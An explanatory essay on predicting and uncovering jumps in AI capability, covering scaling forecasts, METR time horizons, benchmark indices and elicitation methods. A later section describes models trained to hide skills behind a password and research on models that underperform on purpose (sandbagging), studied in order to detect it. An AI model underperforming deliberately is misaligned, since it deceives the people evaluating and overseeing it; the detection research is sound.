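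Real models can also check their work and try again, which makes the change sharper. A system that finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and can recognise a correct one, has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. As attempts become cheaper, a rare success can become routine even if the model doesn't improve.

The choice of problems can also make progress look sudden. An open problem is one that people have tried and failed to solve, or have never properly tried, and mathematicians have already removed most of the easy ones from their lists. An AI system that improved steadily from the level of a schoolchild to that of a good graduate student would solve almost none of the problems on such a list. It would start to solve them only when it approached the level of the people who had left them open, and might then solve many at once. The rise would look sudden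 only because the list had no problems easy enough to measure the earlier progress.

Publication dates also make progress look more sudden. OpenAI released its 372 results on one day, although the model must have found them over some period. Records of solved problems can also lag behind the solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of these years earlier, and the entries changed only after someone found or checked the old proofs.

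None of this rules out a jump in skill. Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier, even with the same harness, so something beyond mathematics had improved quickly. But the olympiad, the ten problems graded at Harvard and the October release were different tests of different systems, so nobody can plot their results on one curve. To find out whether the skill jumped, researchers would need to give successive models the same set of problems, ranging from easy exercises to open questions, and award credit for correct partial arguments.

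The usual lists gave little warning either. In August 2026, the AI evaluator METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* still described faster discovery in mathematics only as likely and hard to benchmark, although submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas within a year.

The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction to the October results bears on emergent intelligence more directly than the totals do. He told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, turned up in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergent intelligence requires this kind of breadth, in which one idea is used on very different problems. Sauer and others had already published the technique, so the model did not have to invent it, but it did have to identify where the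 technique would work.

The size of the jump in usefulness also depends on the user. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can now often get an answer for a few hundred dollars. An engineer has gained much less so far. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the new results. He expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in the papers, and understanding them will take much longer than the model took to write the proofs.

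## Can a jump in capability be predicted?

Researchers can sometimes predict when models will start to succeed at a task, but so far only a short way ahead and only for tasks they have already chosen to test. The best of these forecasts used models trained with about a quarter of the computing power that success would require. Researchers can project broad trends further ahead. For example, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. But a smooth trend in general ability gives little warning of a jump in one particular ability.

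### Measuring very low success rates

As Schaeffer and colleagues found, a small test can miss a weak ability. If each try at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average. The chance of seeing at least one success is about 1% in 100 tries, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. A model ten times as reliable still has about a 90% chance of scoring zero in 100 tries, so a researcher who runs only 100 will probably miss the improvement.

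Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, get round this with a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it has given *r* correct answers. If that takes *K* tries, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. For example, if the second correct answer comes on try 8,000, the estimate is 2/8,000, or 0.025%. The researchers set *r* at 1 or 2 to save computation, and stopped after about 100,000 tries. With so few correct answers, the estimate for any one question is rough, and a lucky early success can make it far too high.

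To make a forecast, they fitted the success rates of small models to this curve:

success rate ≈ exp(−*cN*^(−*α*))

*N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are positive constants that depend on the task. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion.

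| Task | Forecast | Actual result | Error as a share of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (first series) | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code (second series) | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% |
| Reasoning about dates (second series) | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming films from emoji (second series) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error is the best of four results, and the researchers had to fit a separate curve to each question to get it. A single curve for the whole test gave a forecast of 6.55%, which is 9% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in model size, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Even so, the forecasts show that success rates of a fraction of a percent can improve regularly enough to forecast.

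The method failed on tasks that required models to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of the eight tasks, success rose faster than the curve predicts, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 tries, so there were too few results to tell whether they fit the curve.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain two methods for the same task, one of which improves faster with size. The slower-improving method produces most of the successes in small models, and the other takes over in larger ones. A curve based on two methods fit the results better, but a more flexible curve usually does, and the researchers call their test superficial. If they are right, early results could badly mislead a forecaster, because the successes of small models might all come from a crude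 method and give no sign of how quickly a better one was improving. This would especially hinder the detection of emergent intelligence, because the better method might be the one based on general concepts.

PassUntil also needs a quick way to check thousands of answers, and it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. If guessing alone gets 25% of the answers right, a skill that raises the score by a hundredth of a percentage point is very hard to detect.

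### Training small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tune models that still score no better than chance, meaning they train them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at an earlier stage of pre-training than one that is only given a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier this happens.

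The forecast works backwards from this pattern:

1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pre-training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on various numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Extend the pattern down to the few examples that a prompt would contain. The result is the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

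For step 3, Snell and colleagues describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is the slope of the rise, and *E* is the loss at which the rise begins. For step 4, they found that *E* changes with the number of examples, *D*, roughly as *E* = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*, where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants.

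They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made forecasts from copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks they tried, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early they could have forecast successfully. The last column converts this lead into time, assuming that computing power for training grows about fivefold a year.

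| Benchmark | Lead in computing power | Approximate lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

A warning of five to eleven months would be useful to a developer, but those were the longest leads at which forecasts succeeded. On GSM8K, one forecast succeeded but a later one failed. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance, which used models trained with about 1,000 times less compute but covered tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

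The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers also estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large.

Fine-tuning requires a set of training examples, so the forecaster must already know which ability to look for. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, or for models with a different design. They also don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change inside the model, or bring out an ability the model already has. In the second case, the method would partly be detecting an existing capability rather than predicting a future one.

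### A few factors behind many scores

Researchers can also forecast a difficult ability from results on easier tests, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* calls proxy tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using published models instead of training their own.

They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on a set of standard benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

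To predict success at a new task, Ruan and colleagues combine a model's three factor scores, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. The *β* values measure how much each factor matters for the task, and *α* represents the task's difficulty. Within a family, the first factor rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so a forecaster can also estimate how much computing power a family would need to reach a given score. Factor scores gave better forecasts than computing power alone because some families use computing power much more efficiently than others.

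Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The curves accurately predicted where scores would climb, even when most of the weaker models scored barely above chance. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before several stronger models were released, and found in September that the forecasts held for newer models such as Llama-3.1-405B. Forecasts published in advance are better evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known.

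They also predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent, a system that takes many actions to reach a goal, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But one of these tests had only two held-out models and the other only one, so their success could partly be luck.

This method needs some models that already do slightly better than chance, because otherwise there is no rise to fit. Snell and colleagues' method can be used before models reach that point. The factors also describe how abilities have tended to go together in past models, and a new way of training could change that pattern.

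General intelligence is only one possible explanation for the large first factor. A model that trains on more text sees more arithmetic, law and computer code, so it could improve at all of them together even if it learned each separately. The factors can therefore help with forecasts without showing whether a model uses general concepts.

### Matching tasks with abilities

An average benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model will get right, or how the model will do on a different benchmark. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict both by rating the demands of each question.

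They use 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven measure general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five measure areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Length needs its own scale because a mistake is more likely in ten easy sums than in one. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

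GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models.

To measure one ability, the researchers use only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. They group these questions by their level of demand on the ability being measured and fit a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the demand rises. The model's score is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of hard questions would lower its average mark but would barely change this score. The model's scores for all 18 abilities form its ability profile.

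The version published in *Nature*, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), shows how a profile can explain results that seem to conflict. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored between 4.2 and 4.5 for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Its results on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning ranged from 13% to 91%.

| Benchmark | Typical demands | Model's accuracy |
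|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Reasoning at levels 4 to 5 | 13.3% |

The profile of scores across benchmarks shows roughly how much reasoning the model can manage. Someone who looked at only one benchmark might conclude that the model could reason (from GSM8K) or that it could not (from OlymMATH Hard).

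To predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model on the questions' ratings. They measured how often the classifier gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. They compared the classifier with a language model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question.

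| Questions to predict | Classifier using the ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings helped most with unfamiliar material, where forecasts are most useful. But the forecasts' accuracy fell more for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models.

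Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may overstate the result, because in the 2025 version GPT-4o's score was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and neither figure is the percentage of correct predictions.

A profile describes an existing model, so it can reveal tasks that the model could do but nobody has tried. To predict a jump in a future model, researchers would also have to forecast its profile. Size alone would not be enough for that, because the models that reason at length scored much higher on reasoning than their size would suggest. The 18 scales also come largely from studies of human and animal abilities, so a machine might have an ability that its profile would not show.

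### METR's time horizon

The AI evaluator METR measures progress by the length of task that models can complete. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks so that it can time them. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. If a model has a time horizon of four hours and *b* is 1, it has a 67% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its chance of success is 80% or higher only on tasks that take a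 person an hour or less.

The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that a METR researcher discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the figure for Opus 4.5.

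If the trend continues, time horizons will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about nine months. Errors in the human times or in the trend could change this date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and could be 2.3 times higher or lower if METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow. An error of that size would move the nine-month forecast by about four months in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

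Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the tests need tasks that the best models often fail. Without them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest task and can only be estimated by extending the curve. METR (2026) reported in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones, which are expensive. Timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take 27 hours would require 3,240 hours of skilled work, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee.

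The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

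The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what models can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, his benchmark-based estimates of time horizons are 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he based these estimates on models' scores on a general index, not direct measurements. But a large gap is plausible, since real work often has unclear goals and no automatic check. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

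### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It uses the overall pattern of results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Researchers can therefore use it to compare models that took different tests, and scores can keep rising after the best models have nearly perfect results on the older benchmarks.

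Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models that do not reason at length had improved by only 6 points a year. On 11 November 2026, its newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The first model in the series, o1-mini, scored about 137, and adding 14 points a year from there gives about 167. The new record is therefore about half a year ahead of the trend.

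The larger surprise came in 2024, when a new way of training models more than doubled the rate of progress. The earlier trend had been steady, but no one could have predicted the change from it. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the best score would have reached only about 150 by November 2026.

### Can a smooth trend warn of a particular jump?

An overall score can hide large differences in particular abilities. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model an index score of 152 and gives an OpenAI model released the month before 151. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of a set of chess puzzles, and the OpenAI model solved 48%. Someone who knew only the index scores would have expected the two models to do about equally well.

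A jump in one ability may also have little effect on the overall score. If an index were a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a rise from 0% to 80% on one of them would add only two points to a model's score, which could easily look like ordinary progress.

The total can likewise rise faster because of progress in only a few areas. Epoch AI found signs of faster AI progress in three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these subjects, and models are easier to train on them because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

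A trend is more useful when someone knows what level of performance would make a difference. If a job consists of separate tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, the trend in time horizons gives a rough date for when models might complete half of them. In mathematics, nobody knew how reliable a model had to be before it could solve famous open problems in large numbers, so even a perfect forecast of its error rate would not have shown when the jump in solved problems would come.

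A developer worried about a particular ability therefore needs to test for it directly. It could ask current models to attempt the task thousands of times and fine-tune smaller ones to see how soon they succeed, which might give several months' warning. But an ability that nobody thought to test for could appear without any warning from these forecasts, and might go unnoticed even after a model had it.

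## How can abilities that ordinary testing misses be found?

An ability can go unnoticed because a test gave the model a poor chance to show it, or because nobody thought to test for it. To improve a poor test, researchers can give the model better prompts, more time, tools or a little extra training. When researchers deliberately hid skills in models, training on a single good example often restored most of a skill. To look for abilities nobody has thought of, they can have one model invent tasks for another, or study what the model does in ordinary use. None of these methods can prove that a model lacks an ability.

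### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can have a capability that nobody has seen, as long as some reasonable set-up would bring it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, a tester may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not give it a French dictionary.

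One good prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, unless the model is guessing or remembering the answers. Showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, which can't be done by repeating the same one. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), even 128 failures in a row show only that the success rate with that prompt and those settings is probably below about 2.3%.

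Published claims about what AI cannot do often rest on tests of models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. The median paper used a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent rate. That figure is uncertain because most papers did not say when they ran their tests, and the median gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 that did. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it does not show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a better model or set-up.

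### Image models that could do more than they showed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues tracked a hidden ability as it formed. They trained small image generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to combine what it had learned about colour with what it had learned about size.

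The researchers tested copies of the models from different points in training, using three methods:

- **Ordinary prompts** described the circle in the same way as in training.
- **Overprompting** exaggerated the colour. For example, it raised the amount of blue in the instruction from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowered red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.
- **Latent intervention** changed the numbers inside the network directly, by adding or subtracting the components that stood for a property such as "blue".

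| Method | Training steps before it worked | Runs in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | About 8,000 | Some of the five |
| Overprompting | About 6,000 | All five |
| Latent intervention | About 6,000 | All five |

Testing with only ordinary prompts would have found the ability late in some runs and missed it in others. Neither the model's loss nor its accuracy with ordinary prompts showed when the ability had formed.

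Both of the stronger methods failed before about 6,000 steps, so their later success must reflect a change in the model at that point, not just an answer that the methods put into it. Park and colleagues also transplanted the instruction-processing part of a fully trained network into earlier copies. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about 6,000 steps too. The later training had mostly taught the model to connect its instructions with an ability it already had.

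The researchers found a similar delay with photographs of celebrities. They tested whether a model could produce women wearing hats, a combination missing from its training data. Ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million steps, but latent intervention began to work at about 500,000.

These were small models and simple combinations, so the delay could be shorter or longer in a large language model. The circle experiment shows a very modest version of what Krakauer and colleagues call emergent intelligence, because the model had formed separate concepts of colour and size that it could use in a new combination. However, it handled only two properties of a circle, not a broad range of problems.

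### Better prompts, more time and better tools

The easiest way to improve a model's attempt at a task is to change the prompt. Solved examples, a clear answer format and an instruction to work step by step can help, but irrelevant details can lower the quality of its answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

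If a task has several steps, the tester can give the model the correct results of the earlier ones and see whether it can do the rest. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses this method with models that take images as well as text. Suppose a model gives the wrong average for the numbers in a chart. If it gets the average right once it has the numbers, it can calculate averages, and its mistake was in reading the chart. The method also tests how easily false results from earlier steps mislead the model.

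Testing models with more computing time costs more but can reveal much more of their ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models read and write far more tokens than usual. The researchers, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, also let the models summarise old material and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table gives the average gain across six models when the token limit rose from the top of the usual range.

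| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

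The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens sooner than the newer ones did. A fixed token limit can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is.

Some of the benefit of extra attempts depends on knowing which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25 points with feedback from the software on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for the best answer in each attempt, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, as often happened on HealthBench. An ability measured this way is less useful to someone who cannot check the answers, such as a patient asking for medical advice.

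Tools and harnesses can change the result just as much, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The first harness alternated between thinking and acting, the second made a complete plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The first harness also had a different web tool, so how the harnesses organised the work may not explain the whole difference.

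On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. No single harness was best for every model, so a tester who tries only one may underrate some models but not others.

A good harness can be simple. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote harnesses to improve the results of a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. Nearly all of these harnesses made sure that the software could read the model's answer and removed random variation from its choice of words. Both steps help prevent a model that can answer correctly from losing marks because of formatting or chance.

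### Learned prompts and extra training

People can only try prompts they can think of and write down. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses an algorithm to search for a prompt instead. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Nordby inserts extra lists that do not correspond to any word, then gradually adjusts them, but not the model's own parameters, until the model does the task better.

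The number of extra tokens gives a rough measure of how far the model is from an ability:

distance = the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ *T*

*L*(*n*) is the model's loss on the task with *n* learned tokens, and *T* is the loss that counts as success. One very small model had a loss of 19.1 on the task of repeating a single token over and over. One learned token cut the loss to 1.81, and four cut it to 0.0004. Very few learned tokens were therefore enough to bring out the ability, and the model had mainly lacked any sign of what to do. Repeating a string of five tokens was harder to bring out, with a loss of 0.32 even after 64 learned tokens.

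As a check, Nordby used learned prompts to try to improve the same models' predictions of text like their training data. The prompts made no real difference, as expected if the models were already predicting it as well as they could. But when a search for prompts fails on some other task, the ability may be absent or the search may have been poor. Nordby tested only small models, and the method needs access to a model's parameters, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

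Fine-tuning is stronger because it changes the model's parameters, and it can work with few examples. *LIMO* (2025) reports that hundreds of detailed solutions were enough to bring out complex mathematical reasoning in a model that had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training.

The drawback is that fine-tuning may teach a new ability instead of revealing an old one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart by measuring how much information the model absorbs from the examples. Take each example in turn and record how surprising the model finds it before learning from it. Then measure how surprising the fully trained model finds the same examples, and subtract:

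information absorbed = total surprise while learning − total surprise after learning

Both totals are in bits, so if they are 1,000 and 900, for example, the model has absorbed 100 bits. A few bits might be enough to point a model towards a skill it already has, but could not contain a complicated new skill. The proposal rests partly on simplified examples and is not yet a standard test.

### Skills hidden on purpose

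If fine-tuning fails to reveal an ability in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the ability was there. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills in models. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of recovering the skill without the password. Since they knew from the password how well each model could do, they could measure how much of the skill each method recovered.

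| What the researchers used | How much of the skill came back |
|---|---|
| Good solutions to coding or maths problems | Nearly all of it, and often most of it after one example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Good explanations of mistakes in computer code | Much of it, but clearly less than with the password |
| Solutions from a weaker model, Llama-7B | Only part of it, however many examples they used |
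| Rewards for correct answers, with no examples | Most of the coding skill, but little of the maths skill from a very weak start |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a single letter contains much less information than a complete solution and is easier to memorise. A single solution to a coding problem could hardly have taught a model to program, so in that case fine-tuning must have revealed a skill the model already had.

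Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked did much less to unlock the others. Skills were also harder to recover when the lock had been present from the start. In an experiment with very small networks, those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover their skills as those locked later.

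The failures matter most for very capable models. If a model can do something no person can, nobody can write good examples of it, and examples from weaker models may recover only part of the ability. Training with rewards doesn't require examples, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the maths experiment, the models started out too weak to produce enough correct answers to reward.

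Later work supports fine-tuning, with reservations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described training on a few correct examples as a strong method and the most widely adopted one. Models may also underperform without saying so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training worked on versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance with other causes. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they had trained their models to be good at the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to bring back than a skill picked up by chance.

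### When nobody knows what to look for

All of these methods start with a task that someone has chosen. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, leave the choice to a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The process works like this:

1. The scientist sees a sample of the tasks that it has already invented.
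2. It proposes a new type of task, with instructions and a way of marking the answers, and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it is not new and interesting.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if it usually succeeds and a weakness if it usually fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 areas, including puzzles, programming and law, at a cost of about 10 cents per task. The model solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement. A list of separate abilities would not have predicted this failure, because each of the three steps is easy.

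Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic marking (F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic marker was slightly too generous, and it was less reliable on very hard tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a surprising ability.

One published success shows why people still need to check such results. GPT-4o had to work out an object's shape from its front, side and top views, and Lu and colleagues present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Read literally, however, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object could match both. The answer did not mention this conflict, and described a pyramid that was both three and five units high.

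The results also depend on which model invents the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, including more unusual ones, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. Using several scientist models would therefore produce a wider range of tasks. About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete. Because the scientist models were trained on human writing, they might never propose a task that tests an ability people have not described.

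Ordinary use also reveals surprises, because millions of users try things that no tester would. Users made it widely known that capable models could miscount the letters in "strawberry". But people on social media tend to share striking failures, and an unusual success may go unnoticed unless someone with the right expertise sees it. Roman Sauer recognised his favourite technique in two unrelated proofs from OpenAI because he knew it so well. To turn such anecdotes into evidence, researchers need to test the model on new examples of the same task and measure how often it succeeds.

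### Weaknesses behind high scores

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for failures that ordinary testing misses. They started with AI mistakes that users had posted on X and Reddit, sorted them into types, and wrote new questions of each type, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. Each question has three close variants, which makes 544 prompts in 136 groups of four.

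The five best of the 18 models tested gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then counted a group of four variants as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly four times. By this standard, these five models solved an average of 86% of the groups, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 92%. One success can prove that a model has an ability without showing how reliably the model uses it.

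Part of this drop is arithmetic. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual results were better because the mistakes were concentrated on certain prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, got almost every prompt either right every time or wrong every time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models' failures are rarely due to a lack of the underlying ability, since these models solved at least one variant in every group. That conclusion is reasonable for occasional slips but less convincing when a model always fails on one picture, even if it can handle three similar ones. For example, the model may be able to count but unable to separate the overlapping keys on one key ring.

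Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. With more reasoning effort, the share of groups Gemini 4 Carbon solved rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and symbolic groups, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. People, by contrast, found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, and made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

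People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, even after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest, so the 86% figure should not be compared with perfect human performance. Nobody measured how consistently people could answer all the variants. Each question had also caused at least one model to make a mistake, so the results do not show how often models fail in everyday use.

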